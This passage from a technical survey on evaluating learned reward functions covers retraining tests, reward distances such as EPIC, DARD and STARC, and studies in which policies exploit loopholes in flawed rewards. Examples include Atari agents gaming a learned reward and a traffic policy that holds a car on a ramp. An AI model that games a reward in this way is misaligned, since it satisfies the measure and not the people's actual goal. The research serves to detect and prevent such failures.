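Gleave and colleagues ran both kinds of test in a version of PointMaze where the agent has to get round a wall to reach the goal. They learned rewards in four ways. Regression fits a network to ground-truth rewards, and preference comparison fits a network to choices between clips. The other two are versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from the policy's while training the policy to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Both versions take the reward from the classifier, but in one it depends only on the state, and in the other it depends on the state and action.

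For each reward, they trained nine new policies with PPO in the original maze and nine in a maze with the wall moved. A policy that has learned the original maze runs straight into the moved wall.

| Reward | Co-trained policy | Retrained, original maze | Retrained, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | None | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | None | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | None | −5.57 | −5.04 |
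| AIRL, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage (deliberately flawed) | None | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL with states and actions looks as good as the ground truth when judged by its co-trained policy, but it has the worst reward in the table when judged by retraining in the original maze. Unlucky seeds can't explain the gap, since the 95% interval for its retrained policies runs from −31.7 to −29.9, compared with −6.04 to −4.46 for the ground truth. The ground-truth run also shows that PPO can solve the maze when the reward is right. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable for the steps that the co-trained policy takes, but not for the different steps that an untrained policy takes.

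The rewards learned by regression and from preferences worked well in both mazes. In the maze with the moved wall, the preference reward even did better than the ground truth, and the two intervals don't overlap, so the preference reward may have been easier to optimise.

I wouldn't

 read this as evidence that preference learning is more robust than AIRL, because the methods learned from different data. Gleave and colleagues drew the steps for regression and preferences from a preset distribution, not from a policy that was learning alongside the reward. AIRL saw only the expert's steps and those of its own co-trained policy. They also trained AIRL five times and kept the run with the highest ground-truth return, so the selection favoured AIRL if anything.

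Moving the wall didn't separate any rewards that retraining in the original maze had not already separated. The same rewards failed in both.

Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward to defeat evaluation methods. It matches the ground truth except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The low returns suggest that the new policies found this spot. If it had been more remote, they might have missed it, and the reward would have passed the test. Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test of a reward, including policy training, is informative only about the steps that occur during the test.

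### More practice and a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues studied preference learning with clips that do come from a co-trained policy. Their task was HalfCheetah, where the ground-truth reward is mostly forward speed. They used a version that adds the robot's horizontal position to the observations, so the reward network had all the information needed to reproduce the true reward.

Every run used 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how many steps the co-trained policy was trained for between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million in total. They trained 50 new policies at each setting.

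More practice raised the co-trained policy's return but lowered the return of the retrained policies. A researcher who chose the practice time by the co-trained policy's return would therefore have picked the setting that produced the worst rewards for retraining.

McKinney and colleagues attribute this to the data. In an example run with 8 million steps, the clips clustered at high ground-truth reward, while clips from a run with 1 million steps covered the range from low to high reward much better. To see roughly why, suppose the cheetah needs 200,000 steps of practice to run well, and each round collects 40 comparisons. With 1 million steps, a round comes every 20,000 steps, so about 400 comparisons show a cheetah that is still learning. With 8 million steps, a round comes every 160,000 steps, and only about 80 comparisons do.

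They hypothesize that the network overfits to good running and then gives poor guidance to a policy that can't run yet. This is plausible, and it would explain how such a simple reward can go wrong. A linear fit to fast running would still be roughly right at low speeds, but a network with two hidden layers of 256 units can output almost any value there. The experiment doesn't establish the hypothesis because the researchers didn't vary the clips while keeping the practice time fixed. A more direct test would be to add clips of policies that can't run yet to the data from the longest runs, then retrain.

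### Five networks instead of one

McKinney and colleagues examined the cause more closely in a gridworld of 20 by 20 cells, divided into two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The agent earns reward by staying in the inside room. They calculated a nearly optimal policy from the learned reward instead of training a new one. This rules out a failure of the learning algorithm, so any bad behaviour must come from the reward.

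The experiment used 20 seeds. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than their co-trained counterparts, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks as the reward, every new policy did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. The co-trained policies performed about the same with one network or five, so the usual test, which evaluates only those policies, would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

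The co-trained policy mostly stays inside, so there are few clips of the outside room. A network's values there are largely arbitrary, and some are higher than any reward the agent can get inside. An optimal policy goes to the highest one. Averaging the networks helps because their errors tend to differ. If the errors were independent, the average of five networks would have a typical error 45% as large as that of one, so a false peak would be less likely to exceed the real reward.

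In a second gridworld, with 10 by 10 cells and a reward in one corner, new policies did slightly better than the co-trained ones, and more training didn't make them significantly worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the co-trained policy either finds the best behaviour for the current reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails. Neither case is likely to produce the gradual decline they saw in HalfCheetah.

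They also caution that all their environments and true rewards are simple, so failures in harder tasks may have other causes, and ensembles or less practice may not prevent them.

### Loopholes and stronger learners

An earlier experiment found failures in harder tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) taught agents to play nine video games, mostly with a simulated teacher. They then froze the reward from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. The new agents were never significantly better than the original agents, which had trained while the reward was still being learned, and they were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

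In these three games, the learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed, so the agents were optimising the reward by exploiting loopholes in it. HalfCheetah may be different, because a reward that gives no useful guidance to a policy early in training would also produce a low return.

Ibarz and colleagues judged co-training favourably, finding that policies persistently exploited errors only when the feedback had stopped. During co-training, clips of an exploit reach the teacher, who can mark them down. These findings are compatible with McKinney and colleagues' results, because co-training corrects the errors that the current policy finds and can leave others uncorrected.

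A new policy may also be more capable than the old one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards in traffic, pandemic, blood-glucose and Atari simulations. Larger policies got less true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was sudden and came with a change in behaviour.

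In a task where cars join a highway, one of the flawed rewards used average speed instead of commute time. Small policies let the controlled car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. For example, if 19 cars drive at 30 metres per second while the twentieth is stopped on the ramp, the average speed is 28.5. If it merges and all 20 drive at 27, the average is only 27. The reward therefore favours keeping the car on the ramp, even though its passengers never arrive.

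The experiment by Pan and colleagues shows that a reward can pass a retraining test with a small policy and fail with a larger one. They designed these rewards by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often learned rewards have such flaws. Longer training can also expose a flaw. On an Atari game, the true reward rose with the flawed one at first and later fell. A retraining test is therefore more informative if researchers repeat it with larger networks and longer runs.

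### Retraining and transfer tests since 2025

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used Pan and colleagues' simulations to test a method that corrects a hand-written reward, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. A network then learns a correction, mainly by lowering the reward for steps that the original reward scored too highly. The comparisons focus on whatever the current policy is exploiting, much as in Ibarz and colleagues' account of co-training.

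New policies trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks. In the glucose task, though, performance worsened when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used during reward learning. The repair had apparently left flaws that a policy could find only with longer training.

A frozen reward can also work well. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a comparison in which the reward model is frozen after an initial phase while the policy keeps learning. Over ten seeds, this matched training on the true objective in five of seven tasks, including Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. It did far worse in the Absent Supervisor gridworld. The policy continued from the initial phase instead of starting from scratch, so this is a weaker test than full retraining.

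The starting policy matters in robot experiments too, where training from scratch is often impractical. *CriticHack* (2026) optimises robot policies against rewards computed from camera images, with five runs per reward and 512 evaluation seeds. It reports results for the policy at a fixed point in training, which avoids the bias of picking the best checkpoint. But the initial policy had already been updated using Robometer, one of the rewards under test, and that update had raised attempts on the wrong object from 1 to 7 out of 32. This makes it harder to tell which errors come from the new training.

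Other recent work changes the environment. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses RecSim, a simulator of a recommendation system, and removes more and more of each task's preferred genre from the available recommendations, so that the best policy visits states the demonstrations rarely covered. RecSim is small enough that the optimal policy for a learned reward can be calculated exactly, so a low return can't be due to a learning algorithm failing to find that policy.

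The return from two existing methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, fell by about 17 percentage points for every 10% of its time that a policy spent outside the demonstrated states. The return from LowRank stayed roughly flat, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 8.3. According to the paper, this test wasn't run in the highway and four-room environments because ordinary demonstrations there already covered everything relevant to the reward, so plausible changes to the environment didn't move the policy far enough from the data. A changed environment is a hard test only if it leads the policy into states outside the demonstrations, which may be why the moved wall in PointMaze added so little.

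Better data can make transfer easier. Earlier work found that rewards transfer when the expert's demonstrations come from environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a method that chooses which environment to request demonstrations in next, and the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) still describes reward transfer as unreliable for unseen combinations of goals and environment dynamics. It reports better transfer on continuous-control tasks from a method that represents goals and dynamics separately, although the method needs some data from the new setting.

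### When only the policy matters

Whether a policy can be retrained on a frozen reward may not matter to someone who wants one policy for one fixed environment. The co-trained AIRL policies in PointMaze worked about as well as policies trained on the true reward, and they could be used without the learned rewards. Ibarz and colleagues' results also support this view, since co-training gave the best or equal-best agent in every game.

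This is a reasonable reply, but if the reward will be discarded after training, researchers should also compare the method with ones that learn no reward. In RecSim, copying the expert's choices was competitive as long as the environment stayed the same.

The reply also depends on the environment staying fixed. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that will drive in city streets. Imitation may be enough on the track, but training a new policy for the streets requires a reward that still works there. In RecSim, imitating the expert worked less well as the environment changed. In PointMaze with the moved wall, the AIRL policy would have run into the wall, and the AIRL reward couldn't have trained a replacement.

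Even in a fixed environment, the quality of a co-trained policy can depend on when training stops. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the true score drop temporarily during co-training while the learned reward rose, especially when the teacher made mistakes. More feedback can correct such a drop, but a user who stops collecting it during the drop keeps the bad policy. The user therefore needs to check the behaviour of the specific policy before relying on it, even if other training runs did well on average.

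## Comparing reward functions without training a policy

A retraining test takes many training runs and still covers only the steps that the new policies take. On a benchmark task, the researcher has both the learned reward function and the true one and can compare their values directly without training a policy, although it is hard to decide which differences matter.

### Held-out error

The simplest comparison is the held-out error. The researcher keeps some labelled examples out of the training data and measures how far the learned rewards are from the labels. With numerical labels, a common measure is the mean absolute error,

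$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|,$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the learned reward for example *i* and $r_i$ is its label. With preference labels, the error is the share of pairs that the learned reward puts in the wrong order.

A learned reward function can have a low average error and still lead to a policy that fails at the task. In the previous section, the corridor robot's reward network mistakenly gave a reward of 0.2 for bumping into the wall. If all its other predictions were correct and bumps made up 1% of the held-out steps, its mean absolute error would be only 0.002, but a robot following the optimal policy for this reward would never dock.

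Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved general results relating a learned reward function's error to regret, the true return lost by choosing a policy with the learned reward instead of the true one. If the test data cover every possible step in fixed proportions, a small enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error limit above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward function can stay within it and still lead to high regret.

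The corridor illustrates both halves of the theorem. The robot prefers the wall only if the network values a bump at more than 0.081. If bumps make up 1% of the data and the network makes no other mistakes, an error below 0.00081 rules out the bad policy. If bumps make up 0.01% of the data, the original mistake of 0.2 adds 0.00002 to the error, which is well below that threshold. A safe threshold depends on how rare the harmful steps are in the test data, which nobody knows in advance. Fluri and colleagues showed that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for straying from a reference policy, as is common with language models.

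### A benchmark of robot videos

Physical robots rarely come with a ground-truth reward function, so labelled episodes are a practical substitute. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,831 real-robot episodes on 14 types of robot. A vision-language model takes a video and a task description as input and scores the outcome from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). People checked every label and discarded those that didn't fit the video.

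Of 22 models, the team's own fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters had the lowest mean absolute error, 0.665. GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.691, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had an error of 0.906.

The team also checked whether a lower error leads to better policies. In Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they took a reward model at several stages of its training and used each version to improve a policy on three tasks. Accuracy on held-out episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' performance. On a physical arm, they trained policies for two tasks and tested each in 20 trials:

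| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

These results are good evidence that held-out error is useful for judging a single reward model's progress. They are weaker evidence that it can rank different models, because versions of one model probably make similar mistakes in different amounts, and the physical experiment compares only two models.

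Models that make different kinds of mistakes are harder to rank. Suppose half the test episodes are successes, labelled 5, and half are failures, labelled 1. One model scores every success 4 and every failure 2, which ranks every success above every failure but gives an error of 1. A second model scores every episode correctly except the 10% in which the robot fails while blocking the camera, which it scores 5. Its error is 0.4, but a robot trained on its scores can learn to block the camera.

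The ranking can also depend on which episodes are in the test set. The researchers trained a smaller model with and without artificial failures, which they made by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. On episodes from RoboArena, which uses a single robot platform, the errors were almost equal (0.806 with the artificial failures and 0.797 without). On the full benchmark, the error was 0.845 with the artificial failures and 1.450 without.

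Held-out accuracy has also been an unreliable guide for language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models produced poor policies when they were accurate on other text but inaccurate on the policy's own outputs. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test set, was negatively correlated with the improvement in true reward. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted that improvement much better.

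### How EPIC removes harmless differences

Held-out error also counts differences that don't affect the optimal policy, such as potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues developed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes shaping and scale before comparing two rewards.

In an example world with two states, A and B, the agent chooses its next state at each step and gets a reward of 1 whenever it chooses B. The discount factor is 0.9. Shaping this reward with a potential of 10 for B and 0 for A adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for moving from A to B, subtracts 10 from the reward for moving from B to A, and subtracts 1 from the reward for staying in B, since 9 − 10 = −1.

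| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two rewards have the same optimal policy, but their mean absolute difference is 5, which is five times the largest original reward.

EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping. Let *m(s)* be the average reward for going from state *s* to a randomly drawn state with a randomly drawn action, and let $\bar m$ be the average of *m* over all states. The canonical form of a step from *s* to *s′* is

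$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m.$$

For the shaped reward, *m* is 5 at A and −5 at B, so $\bar m$ is 0. The step from A to B becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5. For the original reward, *m* is 0.5 at both states, and the same step becomes 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45, which is also 0.5. The method works because raising a state's potential lowers the reward for every step out of that state by the same amount. The state's average reward *m* falls by that amount too, so subtracting *m* cancels the change.

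EPIC then measures how closely the two canonical rewards vary together, using the Pearson distance,

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where ρ is their correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves ρ unchanged. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. If all four steps in the two-state world have equal weight, the raw rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of about 0.38. Their canonical forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0.

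The weights come from the coverage distribution, which specifies the steps on which the researcher compares the rewards and how often each step occurs. In a large environment, researchers usually collect these steps by running a policy, such as one that acts at random.

EPIC can detect errors that do not reduce the task return. In the first section's three-state example, the user preferred A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranked C above B. Suppose the true rewards for entering A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, while the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. The agent goes to A under either reward, but the EPIC distance is 0.5 if all moves have equal weight. If the true and learned rewards for A are both 10 instead of 2, the distance drops to 0.09, because the error about B and C is smaller relative to the spread of rewards.

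In another example from Gleave and colleagues, two rewards on a nine-cell grid have the same optimal path if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy under one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid a cell with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, even when calculated from moves in which the agent never slips.

They also tested two simpler approaches. The first, correlating the returns of whole episodes, works only if episodes start in the same state. In the two-state world, shaping lowers the return of every episode that starts in B by 10. In a task where a point moves along a line, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. The second approach, searching for the closest equivalent version of a reward, did no better, with a distance of 0.58. It took 31 hours to produce a set of comparisons that took under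 two hours with EPIC. A rougher EPIC estimate took 17 seconds.

### What the regret bound guarantees

A small EPIC distance also limits how badly an optimal policy for the learned reward can do. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and *G* is the expected return under $R_A$, Gleave and colleagues proved that

$$G(\pi_A) - G(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

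The left side is the regret. The norm $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. *K* measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the steps that the optimal policies take. If, at some point in the episode, one of these policies has a 40% chance of taking a step that makes up 1% of the coverage distribution, *K* must be at least 40. If the step is missing from the coverage distribution, no value of *K* is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

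Unlike a test of task return, the bound covers any starting states and any dynamics, provided that the coverage is adequate.

The guarantee is loose, though. In the two-state world, a policy can repeat a single step forever, so *K* is 4 when the four steps have equal weight. With this *K* and a norm of 0.71 (the root mean square of the reward), the bound on regret is about 450 times the distance. No policy in this world can have a return above 10, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.022. The theorem does show that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but for a moderate distance, the evidence for EPIC has to come from experiments.

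### PointMaze and the Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues calculated EPIC distances from the ground truth for the PointMaze rewards in the previous section. They used steps collected from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
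| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column, and this order matches that of the returns that retrained policies earned in the original maze. The AIRL reward with states and actions has distances above 0.71, so its canonical form is negatively correlated with that of the true reward, even though the policy trained alongside it performed well.

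Four rewards are a small sample, and almost any sensible measure would separate the two that are close to the true reward from the two that are far from it. Of the two close rewards, the preference reward had the larger distance but trained better policies in the maze with the moved wall. Stronger evidence comes from measurements during reward learning, when the distance and the regret rose and fell together.

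The learned rewards' EPIC distances changed by less than a factor of two between coverage distributions. With random coverage, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was under the nearest-equivalent search, but with expert coverage it was only twice as far. The researchers also tried deliberately poor distributions, including one that kept the agent in a tiny region without the goal. Only one of these changed the order of the EPIC distances.

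The Mirage reward, however, looks better than any learned reward under both random and expert coverage, even though it produced some of the worst policies in the experiment. A random policy rarely reaches the spot beyond the wall where Mirage gives too much reward, and the expert has no reason to go there.

Mixed coverage exposes the error because the expert's actions take the agent round the wall and the random ones lead it away from the goal. Even then, Mirage is rated slightly closer to the true reward than the state-only AIRL reward, which trained somewhat better policies. A mistake in one place has limited effect on an average over many steps, but an agent trained on the reward can find that place and stay there. The researchers also knew where they had put the mirage, whereas nobody knows whether the coverage distribution includes the places where a new learned reward is wrong.

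### Rewards for impossible steps

EPIC's canonical form uses the reward for moving from each state to a randomly drawn one, even if no such move is possible. The corridor has 16 ordered pairs of cells, but only six are moves the robot can make. Including impossible moves helps if the environment might change and make them possible. But a learned reward has never been trained on these moves, so the values it gives them can be arbitrary.

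Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to find out where each action would lead. It compares the reward for a step with rewards for nearby steps that the agent could take from *s* or *s′*:

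$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',U,Y) - R(s,U,X) - \gamma R(X,U,Y)\right].$$

Here *U* is a random action, *X* is a state that can follow *s*, and *Y* is a state that can follow *s′*. The last term can still include an impossible step from *X* to *Y*, but the two states are close together. Potential shaping does not change the result, and the final distance is again the Pearson distance.

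DARD was tested in two environments, Bouncing Balls and a version of Reacher. In Bouncing Balls, the agent moves to a goal while avoiding balls that bounce around at random. The table gives the reward functions' distances from the ground-truth reward under random coverage.

| Environment | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
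| | Shaped ground truth | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| | Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| | Regression on shuffled steps | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 |
| | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| | Shaped ground truth | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| | Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
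| | Regression on shuffled steps | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards in Bouncing Balls show the cause of EPIC's errors most clearly. The researchers trained one on real steps and the other on shuffled steps, which included impossible combinations of states. Both rewards produced good policies, but EPIC gives the first a distance of 0.690, close to that of an unrelated reward, and the second 0.014. The difference comes from the values the rewards assign to combinations of states that no policy in this environment would encounter.

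In Reacher, EPIC also wrongly rates the preference reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward is. Policies trained on the preference reward got less than half as much return as those trained on the other. DARD ranks the two correctly, but only by a small margin (0.050 against 0.064).

DARD distances are also hard to compare across tasks. A distance of 0.110 in Bouncing Balls goes with a higher return than the ground-truth control run, while a smaller distance of 0.064 in Reacher goes with a 60% loss in return. A user who sees a distance of 0.08 on a new task therefore can't tell whether to expect a good return or a poor one.

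DARD's advantage over EPIC depends on the dynamics staying the same. If the environment changed and made some of the noisy steps possible, EPIC's large distance would be a useful warning. DARD also needs a model of the environment. In these tests, learned models mostly gave nearly the same distances as accurate ones, but with expert coverage in Reacher, errors in the learned model made the rewards look closer to the true reward than they were.

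DARD works badly when all nearby steps have almost the same reward, as Wulfe and colleagues found in PointMaze. Suppose a ball is 2 metres from the goal and moves at most 1 centimetre per step, and the reward is minus its distance to the goal in metres. The available steps then differ in reward by at most 0.02. A learned reward with random errors of that size might still guide the ball from across the maze, but a comparison of neighbouring steps would mostly reflect those errors. Many continuous-control tasks have short time steps and smooth rewards, so this is a serious limitation.

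### STARC and the order of all policies

Skalse and colleagues asked what a reward distance needs to track regret closely, and proposed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC distance first removes both potential shaping and differences in how a reward is divided between an action's possible outcomes, like the 1,000 and −998 on the wet corridor floor. It then scales each reward function to a standard size and measures the distance between the results.

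Their main method for the first step uses the value function of any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The value *V(s)* is the expected discounted return from state *s* under that policy. The canonical form is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[R(s,a,X) - V(s) + \gamma V(X)\right],$$

where *X* is the state that actually follows the action, so it varies only if the environment has chance in it. In the two-state world, the random policy's values are 5 at both states under the original reward, and 5 and −5 under the shaped one. Both rewards then have the same canonical values as before, −0.5 and 0.5. On the wet floor, averaging over the outcomes gives 1 whichever way the reward is divided.

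Two properties connect a distance with regret. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that does at least as well under the learned reward R₂. The regret is the amount by which this lowers the return under the true reward R₁. A distance *d* is sound if, for some constant *U*, the regret is always at most

$$U \times (\text{best true return} - \text{worst true return}) \times d(R_1,R_2).$$

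A distance is complete if, for some positive constant *L*, there is always a pair of policies for which the regret is at least

$$L \times (\text{best true return} - \text{worst true return}) \times d(R_1,R_2).$$

A distance between reward functions is sound if a small value guarantees that optimizing one reward causes little loss under the other, even in the worst case. It is complete if a large value guarantees that the worst-case loss is large. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance has both properties and is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also proved that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

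The constants in this result depend on the environment and may be far apart, so two STARC distances can still disagree about which of two learned rewards is closer to the truth. The definition of regret is also strict, as the paper acknowledges. Two rewards with the same optimal policy have a positive distance if they rank two bad policies differently, which may not matter to someone who will only use the optimal policy.

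EPIC is neither sound nor complete by these definitions. Its regret bound depends on the overall size of the true reward instead of the difference between the best and worst possible returns. In the earlier three-state example, the true rewards are 10, 1 and 0, and the EPIC distance is 0.09. If state A is closed off, the agent can choose only between B and C, and the learned reward always makes it choose the worse one. The agent loses everything it could have gained, but this loss is small relative to the reward of 10 that it can no longer reach. A STARC distance calculated for the changed environment covers only B and C, where the two rewards are exact opposites, so it is as large as possible.

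This objection is fair when the deployment environment is known. When it isn't, a distance that depends on the dynamics can't be calculated for that environment, and EPIC's weaker guarantee may be the only one available. Skalse and colleagues describe distances similar to STARC that don't need the dynamics, but these also have weaker guarantees.

They also criticise DARD, for which no one had proved a regret bound. In their counterexample, the agent moves through three states in a fixed cycle, whatever it does. Two reward functions are zero for every step in the cycle and differ only for impossible steps. Every policy therefore gets zero return under both, but the DARD distance between the two functions is positive.

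### How closely the distances track regret

To compare the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions and many random environments with 32 states and four actions. They calculated the regret of the optimal policies for each pair, then the correlation between regret and each of 223 measures across the pairs.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
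| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with the same kind of scaling | 0.856 |
| STARC, with sums of absolute values instead of squares | 0.873 |

EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret, and STARC with the same scaling accounts for about 73%. STARC's value-function method beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations of scaling and distance. The scaling also matters a lot, since one alternative reduced the correlation with regret for EPIC's canonical form from 0.778 to 0.052.

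These tests used random rewards in small random environments, where the researchers could compute everything exactly. Learned rewards have more systematic errors, and robots have continuous states. For a more realistic test, the researchers estimated one STARC distance from samples in Reacher. This distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite rewards.

| Reward compared with the ground truth | Estimated distance | Exact or expected distance |
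|---|---|---|
| Shaped ground truth | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Negative of the ground truth | 1.71 | 2 |

The distances are in the order the researchers expected, but a reward equivalent to the ground truth appears to be almost halfway from the ground truth to its negative. They suggest that sampling errors add up because the estimate sums absolute values, so noise is always positive. That can't be the whole explanation, since the distance to the negative came out too low. Noise seems to have pushed all the estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

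They don't consider this a fundamental problem for ranking rewards, and it wasn't one in this experiment. But the gap between equivalent and opposite rewards shrank from 2 to 0.81, which makes it harder to distinguish a good learned reward from a mediocre one. A single estimated distance is hard to interpret without a control. Researchers could include a shaped copy of the ground truth in every comparison to show how large a distance noise alone can produce.

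### Comparing rewards from few steps

Researchers often have only a file of recorded steps with their rewards and can't query the reward function for other steps. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC estimates become unreliable when most pairs are missing from the data.

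Their example has eight states and a constant reward of 1, with random potential shaping. If EPIC removes the shaping correctly, a given step has the same canonical reward in every simulation. Over 1,000 simulations, that reward's standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. The estimate divides each sum of rewards by the number of steps complete data would contain, so missing steps distort the averages meant to cancel the shaping.

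An alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages only over states that follow each other in the data. Because these averages no longer cover the same states, they don't remove all of the shaping. SRRD adds four more averages, most of them over states one step further ahead, to cancel the remainder. If *M* is the largest potential and *Z* the largest unshaped reward, missing data can leave a relative error of up to *M/Z* with EPIC, 2*M*/3*Z* with DARD and *M*/3*Z* with SRRD. This result assumes the data contain nearly all the steps that naturally follow from the recorded states, which may not be true of a small dataset.

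In simulations with 20-by-20 grids, the researchers sampled steps from two equivalent rewards and checked how close each distance came to zero. SRRD approached zero with fewer samples than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did barely better than a comparison that did not remove shaping.

A further experiment used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of recorded behaviour, based on a reward function computed from that behaviour. It covered seven domains, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft's own score as the reward, SRRD identified 76.5% correctly, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. With rewards learned by AIRL, DARD was slightly more accurate than SRRD, at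 78.1% compared with 77.0%.

Identifying agents is a reasonable use of a reward distance, but it doesn't test whether the distance predicts regret. Two agents could have clearly different rewards that lead to equally good policies. In some domains, the researchers also added potential shaping to the hand-written rewards, which is the distortion SRRD is designed to remove.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that the STARC distances with the best results need value functions. In a large environment, estimating these means training a separate neural network for each reward, which they argue defeats the purpose of avoiding policy training. This does take extra computing, and the Reacher estimates suggest that accuracy can suffer too. But estimating the value of a fixed policy is easier than finding a good policy, since the agent doesn't have to explore or improve. The main SRRD experiments leave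 STARC out, so they don't show whether SRRD or STARC is better for a given amount of computing.

### A trusted reference and enough coverage

Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true reward requires a reference reward that someone already trusts. Benchmarks supply one, but a learned reward that matches it will share its flaws. For example, the original CARLA reward ranks a car that crashes halfway through its route above one that stays parked, and a learned reward at distance zero from it would do the same.

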